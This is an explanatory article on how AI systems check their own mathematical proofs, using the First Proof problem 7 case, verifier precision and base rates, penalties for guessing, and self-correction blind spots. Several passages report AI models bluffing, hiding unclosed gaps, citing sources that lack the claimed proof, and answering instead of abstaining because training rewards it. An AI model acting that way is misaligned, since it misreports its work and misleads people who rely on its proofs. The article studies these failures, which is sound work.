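# How an AI system can catch its own wrong proofs, and how mathematicians decide what to read

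## Plausible proofs, correct proofs and certified proofs

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from definitions and from results that mathematicians already accept. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now write proofs of research theorems faster than people can read them, and some of these proofs are wrong. In *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026), the Harvard mathematician Lauren Williams says that AI output can look convincing and that finding a mistake in it takes a lot of time.

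Developers have responded by building systems that check their own proofs and withhold the ones that fail. The proofs these systems release may be plausible, correct or certified. A plausible proof reads as if a specialist had written it. In a correct proof, every step follows from what came before. In a certified proof, a computer program has checked each step.

### A plausible proof that fails

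In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a public test for AI systems, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), with ten questions from their own research whose answers they had found but not yet published. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its AI agent for mathematical research, on all ten. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of the agent, Aletheia A and Aletheia B, which use different underlying models.

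Problem 7 concerns a uniform lattice in a real semisimple group, a certain kind of infinite group of symmetries. The lattice contains an element of order two, a symmetry that undoes itself when applied twice. The question is whether any compact manifold without boundary can have this lattice as its fundamental group and also have a universal cover that is acyclic over the rational numbers. A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, and its fundamental group records the loops in it. The universal cover is the space unrolled so that no loop remains. "Acyclic over the rational numbers" means that the cover has no holes when they are counted with homology, the standard algebraic method, using rational numbers.

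Aletheia A correctly answered no. In outline, its argument starts by supposing that such a manifold exists, with universal cover X. The element of order two moves every point of X, and applying it again brings each point back, so the points of X fall into pairs. Gluing each pair together gives a smaller space, Y. For a shape with finitely many pieces, the Euler characteristic is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on through the higher dimensions. X has two pieces for every piece of Y, so its Euler characteristic is twice that of Y, and so even. But X has no holes, which forces its Euler characteristic (in the version that suits unbounded spaces) to be 1 or −1. This is a contradiction, so the manifold cannot exist.

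The doubling rule holds for finite shapes. For example, a sphere has Euler characteristic 2, and gluing its opposite points together gives a quotient, the projective plane, with Euler characteristic 1. But X is infinite, and counting its pieces gives infinity minus infinity. Mathematicians therefore compute its Euler characteristic from the number of holes in each dimension (the Betti numbers), which need not double when the number of pieces does. Shmuel Weinberger, who set the problem, describes an infinite space with a symmetry of this kind where the space and its quotient both have Euler characteristic 1. He found the same shortcut in some answers the organisers had obtained from other AI models.

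Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, identifies the false line. Here χ is the Euler characteristic and L is the Lefschetz number, which measures how the symmetry acts on the homology of X. Aletheia A correctly derived L = ±1 and χ(Y) = ½(χ(X) + L), but then asserted χ(X) = 2χ(Y). Substituting this into the formula for χ(Y) gives L = 0, which contradicts L = ±1. In Weinberger's example, χ(X), χ(Y) and L all equal 1, so the formula for χ(Y) holds but χ(X) = 2χ(Y) does not.

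A reader might pass this because the rule is familiar and true in the case that textbooks treat most often, and because the conclusion is true. Aletheia A even attached a finiteness condition to the rule, finite Betti numbers, but that condition is too weak because Weinberger's space meets it. Aletheia's final review, in which the Gemini 3 Deep Think model acts as a journal referee, judged the proof "fixable", meaning that it had a sound core with minor errors, and rewrote it. The rewritten proof was still critically flawed, yet the three simpler AI checkers Sun gave it to all passed it repeatedly. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did catch the flaw when Sun asked it to find errors rather than to say whether the proof was correct, though Sun suspects that its training had included online discussion of the problem.

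### What a check can get right and wrong

Aletheia's answers are informal proofs, written in ordinary mathematical prose for human readers. Even when people write them, informal proofs are full of tacit assumptions and gaps, and quite often contain small mistakes, as De Toffoli and Duede note in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. The usual account is that they work because a mathematician could, in principle, expand each one into a formal proof, which is written in a computer language with every rule and inference explicit, so that software can check every step. Such software is called a proof assistant, and the one mathematicians use most is Lean.

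Most AI systems for mathematics write informal proofs and check them informally. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes Aletheia as a loop that generates, verifies and corrects proofs. A generator writes candidate proofs, and a verifier judges them. Both may be the same language model given different instructions.

When a proof fails the check, the system can self-filter by withholding the proof and reporting no solution. Answering "no solution found" instead of giving a proof is called abstention. Both versions of Aletheia gave no solution to four of the ten problems, either because they explicitly answered "No solution found" or because they ran out of time.

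A verifier's verdict can turn out in four ways, and problem 7 includes an example of each. Aletheia B also answered no, but used a different argument, showing that a whole number had to be both even and equal to 1 or −1. All three experts judged that proof correct. Sun then ran a stricter verifier on both answers. This verifier splits a proof into steps, tries to write each step out in full with a source for every outside theorem, and passes the proof only if it succeeds on every step.

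| | The verifier passes the proof | The verifier discards the proof |
|---|---|---|
| **The proof is correct** | Correct acceptance: Aletheia's final review passed Aletheia B's answer | False rejection: the step-by-step verifier refused Aletheia B's answer |
| **The proof is wrong** | False acceptance: Aletheia's final review revised Aletheia A's answer and let it through | Correct rejection: the step-by-step verifier discarded Aletheia A's answer |

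The verifier falsely rejected the proof because Aletheia B assumed that the lattice was a group of matrices. Specialists in this area make this assumption without comment, but the general definition does not guarantee it. When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, the verifier passed the proof.

The literature is inconsistent about what to call the error of passing a wrong proof. Feng and colleagues call it a "false positive", whereas Sun calls it a "false negative". The terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" avoid the confusion.

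Two further measures describe what a user of the whole system receives. Precision is the share of released proofs that are correct, and coverage is the share of problems for which the system releases a proof. Aletheia A released proofs for six of the ten problems and the experts accepted four, so its coverage was 60% and its precision 67%. A system can usually raise its precision by lowering its coverage. If it released only one proof for the ten problems and that proof was correct, its precision would be 100% and its coverage 10%.

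### Four questions inside "is it right?"

Someone who asks whether a machine proof is right may want to know whether the theorem is true, whether this argument proves it, whether it is the theorem somebody asked for, or whether it is new. The First Proof problems show how easily one answer can be yes and another no.

A proof can be correct only if its conclusion is true. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), another attempt at the same ten problems, answers yes to problem 7 and treats every outstanding proof obligation as met. Weinberger and his co-authors prove that the answer is no, so the argument for yes must contain an error, even if nobody has located it. On problem 1, a model reasoned correctly but reached a false conclusion because it had assumed a false statement about two probability measures.

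Aletheia A's answer to problem 7 has the opposite fault, because its theorem is true but its argument does not prove it. An answer can also cite a source for an argument that the source does not contain. In another answer to problem 1, a model cited a note on the homepage of Martin Hairer, who had set the problem, and described it as a detailed proof, but the note contained only a very short sketch.

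Models also prove the wrong theorem. Problem 2 requires one function that works for every representation in a family, but some attempts built a different function for each representation, a much easier result that was already known. On problem 5, Aletheia B read the term "slice filtration" in an archaic sense, and the reviewers classed its answer as a misinterpretation without checking the mathematics further. A verifier that only checks whether each step follows from the last will miss this kind of failure.

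Checking whether a proof is new requires a search of the literature. Tamara Kolda, who set problem 10, judged the best AI answer correct and more efficient than her own. She then searched for its main idea and found it in an earlier paper, which the AI answer had not cited.

A certificate from a proof assistant can show that a theorem is true and its proof is correct, but not that the result is new. For example, Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, lists a library containing a formal proof of a theorem about unit distances in the plane. A separate tool compares the library with a short file that states the theorem, and confirms that the library proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms. The certificate applies only to the statement in the file, so a person still has to read the file and decide whether it says what mathematicians meant.

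Certifying a proof does not make it readable. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be something that people can share and understand, and they have a point about current practice. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) rewrites an AI system's Lean proof in prose because the original was hard to understand. Its author wrote this version with a good deal of help from ChatGPT and checked it by hand.

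### Why right answers do not teach right proofs

Developers improve these models with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The easiest way to score mathematics is to compare the final answer with an answer key. Abouzaid and colleagues point out that every problem in FrontierMath, a well-known set of expert-level problems, has an integer or a symbolic expression as its answer, which makes grading automatic and suits this kind of training. Sheryl Hsu of OpenAI says in Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) that proofs, unlike numerical answers, are not easy to check.

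Suppose a model is trained with a score of 1 when its final answer matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A sound derivation scores 1, but so does a lucky guess or a derivation with a false step that happens to reach the same answer. Admitting "I could not close this gap" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the model loses nothing by hiding the gap. This training still helps because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often, but it does not score the steps themselves.

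Checking only the final answer doesn't show whether a proof is correct. Problem 7 has a yes-or-no answer, so under such a check a coin toss would score half on average, and Aletheia A's flawed proof would have scored full marks. If the task is "prove that the following holds", the conclusion is already in the question, so there is no answer to check.

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

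Checking became urgent because the theorems changed within about twenty months.

- **Spring 2025.** A study called *Proof or Bluff* found that models wrote weak proofs for olympiad problems. In a thread of the Lean community (2025) named after it, Kim Morrison quoted the model Claude 3.7 as asserting that each point of a metric space lies in only finitely many open sets. On the number line, zero lies in every open interval around zero, and there are infinitely many of those.
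- **July 2025.** An experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, for 35 points out of 42 and a gold-level score. It worked without tools or internet access, and three former medallists graded its proofs. On the sixth problem it offered no answer. A Google DeepMind system reached the same score.
- **January 2026.** An AI system solved Erdős problem 728, from the list of questions that Paul Erdős left behind. It was the first problem on that list that an AI had solved autonomously with no earlier solution in the known literature.
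- **February 2026.** First Proof drew many AI answers, nearly all in prose. Castelvecchi reports that Lean had verified only one, and that in May it was still unclear whether some of the others were correct. The organisers graded a second round more formally between March and June, with four systems, as *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes.
- **May 2026.** An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood for 80 years.
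- **September and October 2026.** OpenAI released a proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics, and then hundreds of solutions to other open questions.
- **20 November 2026.** Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, which concerns the behaviour of the prime numbers.

Some results in this period were easier for readers to check than others. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* covers an AI counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that polynomial maps of a certain kind always have a polynomial inverse. The counterexample is a short list of polynomials, and anyone with a computer algebra program can check it without knowing how the AI found it. A long proof in prose can't be checked this way, and one false line about Euler characteristics is enough to invalidate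 it.

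## Setting the standard: how many wrong proofs may get through

Verifiers make mistakes, so a developer has to decide how many wrong proofs may get through. One standard is a minimum precision, such as 99% of released proofs being correct. Whether a verifier meets it depends on the base rate, the share of candidate proofs that are correct before checking.

### How the base rate changes precision

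Let *b* be the base rate, *a* the share of correct proofs that the verifier passes, and *f* the false acceptance rate, meaning the share of wrong proofs that it passes. Among all candidates, a fraction *b* × *a* are correct and pass, and a fraction (1 − *b*) × *f* are wrong and pass. Therefore:

precision = (*b* × *a*) / (*b* × *a* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate proofs, of which 100 are correct (these numbers are invented). The verifier passes 90% of the correct proofs and 5% of the wrong ones. It releases 90 correct proofs and 45 wrong ones, so its precision is 90/135, or 67%. A third of the proofs the user receives are wrong, despite the 5% false acceptance rate, because there are nine wrong candidates for every correct one.

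To reach 99% precision, the verifier could release only one wrong proof for every 99 correct ones. If it released 90 correct proofs, it could release only about 0.9 of the 900 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of about 0.1%. Passing all 100 correct proofs without rejecting more wrong ones would raise its precision only to 69%.

The table applies the same verifier to 1,000 candidates at different base rates.

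| Base rate | Correct proofs released | Wrong proofs released | Precision | False acceptance rate needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 95% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 90 | 45 | 67% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 15% | 0.009% |

A verifier that looks reliable on competition problems can therefore release mostly wrong proofs on open ones. In one very small test, the blog post *Proof Left as an Exercise for the Reader* asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to prove problems of both kinds, and to end with a set sentence if the model had no complete proof. It then gave the remaining proofs to the same model in a fresh session and asked whether they had significant gaps. On the twelve problems of the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, eight proofs passed both filters, and the author judged seven of them correct. On six open Erdős problems, one proof passed, and it depended on a theorem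 that the model had probably made up.

The filter let through one of five wrong attempts on the Putnam and one of six on the Erdős problems, which is about the same rate. Precision fell from 88% to zero because the Erdős attempts included no correct proofs. With so few problems, these rates are very rough, and the author thought as few as five of the eight Putnam proofs the filter accepted might be right.

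A developer also needs many wrong proofs to show that a verifier meets a strict standard. If the verifier rejects all *n* wrong proofs in a test, the usual 95% upper limit on its false acceptance rate is about 3/*n*. To show a rate below 0.1%, the verifier must therefore reject all of about 3,000 wrong proofs.

### Asking for several checks

A developer can also run several checks and release a proof only if it passes all of them. Suppose three checks each have the error rates in the illustration, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one check on a proof doesn't make a mistake by another more likely. A correct proof passes all three with probability 0.9³, or 73%, and a wrong proof with probability 0.05³, or one in 8,000. On average, about 73 correct proofs and 0.1 wrong ones pass, so precision is about 99.8%.

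Now suppose that 2% of the wrong proofs, 18 of the 900, pass every check. Each check still passes 45 wrong proofs, made up of these 18 and 27 of the other 882. Requiring three passes removes nearly all of the 27 but none of the 18, so precision stops near 80%.

| Checks that must all pass | Correct proofs released | Wrong proofs, independent errors | Precision | Wrong proofs, 2% fool every check | Precision |
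|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 45 | 67% | 45 | 67% |
| 3 | 73 | 0.1 | 99.8% | 18 | 80% |
| 10 | 35 | almost none | almost 100% | 18 | 66% |

When the checks share errors, ten do no better than one, because the later checks catch no more wrong proofs but still discard correct ones. Even if every correct proof survived, the 18 wrong ones would limit precision to 85%. A developer who measures each check separately will not detect the shared errors, because each check has a false acceptance rate of 5% whether or not the checks share errors.

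Three simple checkers repeatedly passed the flawed proof of First Proof's problem 7, so it is a real case of a shared error. More varied checks can help. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) took 140 wrong proofs of olympiad problems and searched for instructions that would get a small open model, GPT-OSS-120B, to find the error in each. With the strictest single instruction, "Extreme Skeptic", the model found 108 of the errors. Another instruction told it to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With a set of twelve instructions, the model found all but three of the errors.

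That result somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the search had tuned the instructions on the same 140 proofs. With a different model, Qwen3.5-35B, the twelve instructions caught only 90 of the errors, so 50 wrong proofs got past all twelve. The instructions were also too strict to use alone, and some rejected more than a third of the correct proofs.

Naik and colleagues therefore built a second set of twelve checks and accepted a proof if it passed at least eight. Five use the same general instruction, and seven look for particular kinds of fault. If the checks had the error rates in the illustration and erred independently, requiring eight passes would keep more than 99% of the correct proofs, whereas requiring all twelve would keep only 28%. But either rule would accept a wrong proof that passes every check.

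Repeating a check adds even less when the model is consistent. If three runs of one instruction always give the same verdict, they catch no more wrong proofs than one run would. Consistency is useful because it makes a verdict reproducible, but a reproducible verdict can still be wrong.

### Why models guess

The generator can also raise precision by abstaining. If it withheld half of its 900 wrong proofs in the illustration, the base rate of correct proofs would rise from 10% to 18%, and the precision of a single check from 67% to 80%. But models often produce an answer when they should abstain.

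Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, blame hallucinations on the way developers score models. They compare a model to a student taking an exam where a blank scores no better than a wrong answer. Training against an answer key works the same way. Even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns 0.01 points on average, which is more than a blank earns. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

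"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten popular benchmarks, nine of which gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so the preference for guessing carries over into the models people use.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the paper, gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors, but is slightly less accurate. When the researchers told the models that only correct answers earned credit and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini scored higher.

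Scoring is only part of their explanation. Models first learn by predicting text, and some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, can't be worked out from patterns. By their analysis, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. Later training could teach it to abstain on such questions. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, says that hallucinations (confident falsehoods) are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

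### A penalty that makes abstaining pay

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model that is right with probability *p* expects *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points from answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t* and solves for *L*:

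*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75%, 9 for 90% and 99 for 99%. (The 2025 paper misprints the second value as 2.) In the illustration, releasing the 90 correct and 45 wrong proofs would earn 45 points at a penalty of 1. At a penalty of 3, releasing them would lose 45 points, so the system would do better to release nothing.

Examiners have long used such penalties, for example in older versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to existing mainstream benchmarks and stating the scoring rule in each question. They argue that no single model can be best for everyone when the penalty is unstated, but that a model can adjust to a stated threshold.

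The 2026 paper tests four models from 2025 on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered with and without a simple consistency check, in which it wrote two answers and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The table gives average scores per question. The rule described rewarded abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalty.

| Model | Accuracy without and with the check | Score at penalty 1, rule not stated | Rule stated | Rule stated, with the check |
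|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 and 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 and 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 and 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 and 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced errors, but it also lowered accuracy for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have dropped it. Stating the rule raised every model's score at a penalty of 1, and adding the check raised it further. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, though not enough, since a model that is told the penalty for a mistake can still be overconfident that its answer is right. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

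Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model could do well on such a test and still guess in ordinary use. This matters less for a proof system, because its developer writes the instructions and can include a threshold. Kalai and colleagues also concede that the three outcomes (right, wrong and abstain) are crude. This is a problem for proofs, since omitting a trivial case would be penalized as heavily as a fatal flaw.

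The rule is harder to apply to proofs because it needs a grader that can tell right from wrong, and a research proof has no answer key like SimpleQA's. Suppose the grader is the verifier from the illustration, which wrongly rejects 10% of correct proofs. At a penalty of 9, the expected score for submitting a correct proof is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a model gains nothing on average by submitting it, even with full confidence in the proof. In effect, the rule rewards confidence that the grader will pass the proof, which matches confidence in the proof itself only when the grader is accurate.

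### How much current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing on a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from 28 October, reports rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later OpenAI released two new models, and the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

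These figures are about facts, not proofs, and a model that guesses dates may behave differently when it can't fill a gap in a proof. They are most relevant to citations, since a proof that relies on an invented theorem contains a factual guess.

A low rate does not show that a model knows much either. In Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, has the lowest rate, 1%. The firm therefore also publishes a combined score that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores abstentions. A model scores zero when it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 and the implied threshold for answering is 50% confidence.

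The October figures show how much the choice of penalty matters. The table gives approximate results per 100 questions, calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Score with no penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 65 | 48 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 58 | 54 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 48 | 46 | 29 |

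Opus 5.5 ranks first when there is no penalty for mistakes, Carbon when the penalty is 1, and Argon when it is 9. The last column is calculated as if the models would answer the same questions under the harsher rule, though a model told about the rule might abstain more.

Artificial Analysis includes this test in its overall model ranking, so abstaining now helps a developer on at least one prominent leaderboard. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

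### A verdict or a probability

A verifier can give a yes-or-no verdict or a probability that the proof is correct. The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the proofs given a 90% probability are correct, and likewise for other probabilities.

A useful verifier has to be calibrated, but it also has to give correct proofs higher probabilities than wrong ones. In the illustration, where 10% of the candidates are correct, a verifier that gave every proof a probability of 10% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them.

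Calibration can also fail when the problems change. If 50% of the proofs submitted to the verifier in the illustration are correct, a proof that passes has a 95% chance of being correct. That chance falls to 67% if only 10% of the submitted proofs are correct. A developer who set the probabilities on competition problems would overstate them on harder research problems, and would need to recalibrate on graded proofs of those problems.

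Training can also damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues note that models are often well calibrated after learning to predict text, but may become less so in later training. They suggest testing how a model acts instead of asking it for a numerical confidence. The tester states several confidence thresholds and compares the model's correct answers, errors and abstentions at each one. They call this "behavioral calibration".

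Someone who releases proofs automatically needs a verdict with a known precision, because nobody will weigh a probability before each proof goes out. Calibrated probabilities still help set the cut-off. If the system releases only proofs rated above 90%, its precision will be at least 90%, and usually higher, since some of those proofs will be rated 95% or 99%.

A mathematician with fifty candidate proofs and time to read three needs the probability that each is correct, or at least a ranking. If each proof is only marked pass or fail, twenty might pass, with no way to choose among them. The twelve checks of Naik and colleagues could give a rough ranking, because a proof that passes all twelve is probably more likely to be correct than one that passes eight, even though both count as accepted.

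Anyone who builds on machine proofs needs probabilities too, because the risks accumulate. If a theorem depends on ten machine-proved lemmas, and each independently has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct is about 90%. If each lemma has only a 90% chance, the chance that all ten are correct falls to about 35%.

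## Why a model overlooks its own mistakes, and how to make it look again

A system that checks its own proofs relies on checking being easier than proving. People can often follow an argument and spot a mistake in it even if they could never have discovered the argument themselves. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at judging proofs than at writing them. The wider the gap, the more a model can gain by checking its own work. But models often miss mistakes in proofs they have just written, including some they would catch in another setting.

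### Where checking is easier than proving

Checking is easiest relative to solving when the check follows fixed rules. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by scanning each row, column and box, however long it took to solve. The kernel of a proof assistant likewise checks a formal proof by applying a fixed list of rules to each step. Some answers are also quick to check. For example, a reader can substitute a solution back into its equation.

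Facts are harder to check, because checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that checking helped models most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and less on questions of knowledge. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models can judge facts better than they produce them, but only at certain levels of exposure to those facts in training. It also cites earlier work on tasks where models write answers better than they judge them.

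A proof in prose falls in between. If a line follows from the previous one by simple algebra, the verifier only has to do the algebra. But "it is straightforward to verify" can stand in for a page of work, which the verifier has to supply before it can tell whether the line holds. The more the writer leaves out, the smaller the advantage of checking over proving.

Naik and colleagues describe two ways that verifiers fail on olympiad proofs. A verifier may repeat the flawed inference and approve it, or it may invent a missing justification and then pass the proof as if the proof had included it. Both failures were common in all the models they studied.

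Even so, checking olympiad proofs seems to take less ability than writing them. Naik and colleagues scored six models as verifiers by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs they pass and the share of wrong proofs they reject. Random guessing scores 50%. The small open model Qwen3.5-35B scored 76.6%, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 87.7%. That difference is modest given how much better the largest models are at solving such problems. On more advanced mathematics, *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) finds that leading models miss critical errors and that the best provers are not always the best verifiers. Developers therefore have to test how well a model checks proofs, even if they already know how well it writes them.

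### What has changed since 2023

Song (2026) recounts in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that Jie Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that models became less accurate when they corrected themselves within the same conversation and without outside feedback. The models must therefore have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones.

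Models have since learned to recheck their work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) counted words such as "wait" and "however" in the examples developers use to train models. The median example contained none in the ordinary collections, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models, which think at length before answering. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists several methods that improve self-correction, including reinforcement learning.

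The change is visible in models' outputs. Lu and colleagues searched them for phrases such as "let me check" and found these in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases show that a model paused, but not that it checked well. Still, the 2023 result describes models that seldom checked their work. When a reasoning model finishes a proof today, it has often already checked it once and missed any mistake that remains.

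Researchers have proposed three causes for the mistakes that remain, and each suggests a different remedy. If the earlier reasoning biases the check, a fresh session should help. If the model has blind spots, a different model has to do the check. If training has rewarded bluffing, the same model may find the flaw when asked to look for one.

### The earlier reasoning biases the check

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), who developed Aletheia, noticed that their model could recognize flaws it had overlooked while writing when they separated its final answer from the preceding thinking and gave it well-chosen instructions. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, they suggest that a long stretch of thinking may act as misleading support for the answer. A language model picks each word according to its probability given all the text so far, so after pages of argument for a claim, "this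 is correct" may become a likely continuation even if the claim is false.

Tsui tested a simple version of this idea by putting the same error in two places. In one example the question is what 1 + 1 equals, and the wrong answer, 3, appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The model corrected the user but let its own answer stand. Tsui defines the blind spot as

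blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

If a model corrected 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own, its blind spot would be 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct these errors but weren't doing so unprompted.

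These errors were planted, however. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may not know enough to recognize some of the rest.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found a similar effect in programming. They asked models to fix real software bugs and then rate the fixes from 0 to 10, and used tests to determine which fixes worked. Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one. It was 0.99 when a model rated its fix in a new conversation, 0.92 in the next turn of the same conversation, and 0.89 in the same reply as the fix. The ratings rose most for broken fixes.

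Where the fix appeared in the conversation mattered, but telling a model that it had written the fix made little difference by itself. Allowing the models to reason for longer did not consistently help either.

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) found a much smaller benefit. He planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% and one in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored only 21.7%. The evidence is fairly weak because the review records are transcriptions without the models' raw output.

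Starting a fresh session is easy and sometimes helps a lot. But none of these experiments used research proofs, and Tsui's result on natural mistakes suggests that a fresh session won't be enough for those.

### The same model has the same blind spots

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source system that writes and checks proofs for research problems. The earliest versions used one model for both jobs, in separate calls. The verifier often missed subtle flaws, even though it never saw the prover's reasoning. An and colleagues blame the habits of reasoning that the prover and verifier shared, since leftover context can't explain the misses.

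Lu and colleagues studied shared habits on a larger scale. They gave nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions, to 37 open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. One model, the solver, answered a problem. A verifier, which was either another model or the same one, then reasoned about the answer and judged it correct or incorrect. The researchers had reference answers or fixed rules for every problem, so they could tell when the verifier was wrong.

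To measure how much a check helps, they subtracted the solver's accuracy from the verifier's precision:

verifier gain = precision after checking − accuracy before checking

In the earlier illustration, 10% of all candidates and 67% of the released ones were correct, so the gain would be 57 percentage points. The gain is also roughly the improvement a user gets when the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues confirmed this relationship by running 144 pairs of models with up to ten attempts per problem.

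The table summarizes their findings for the 21 models that had training beyond text prediction.

| Who checks the answer | Verifier gain | False acceptance rate among better solvers |
|---|---|---|
| The solver itself | Smallest | Higher |
| Another model from the same family | Somewhat larger | Higher |
| A model from a different family | Largest | Slightly lower |

The better a model was at solving problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself and other models in its family. Training for reasoning raised the Qwen3 models' average solving accuracy by 35.4% and made them better at checking answers from other families, but it also made them accept more of their own wrong answers.

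Similarity seems to matter even between two models from different families. Lu and colleagues compared the wording of solutions across 108 such pairs. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted and the smaller the gain from verification.

Another explanation for the small gains from self-checking, offered by Lu and colleagues, is that reasoning models have already checked their work while writing it. The two explanations are compatible, since the mistakes that remain after a model's first check are probably the ones it is worst at detecting. The study is a limited guide to proofs because it judged answers rather than proofs, and its models are now old and fairly small.

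*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent at catching random errors and still miss the ones its own generator tends to make. A fair test must therefore use wrong proofs from that generator rather than other people's errors.

Another model may not be independent either. In Song's experiment, one review by the model that wrote the material and one by GPT-5.4, from another developer, together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by the original model found 42.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Song also cites a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer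 about 60% of the time, and the more accurate models had more errors in common.

### Training rewards bluffing

Feng and colleagues also suggest that training may encourage the model to guess or bluff. Scoring that gives no credit for abstaining encourages this on factual questions. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) works out when reinforcement learning would teach a model to bluff about proofs.

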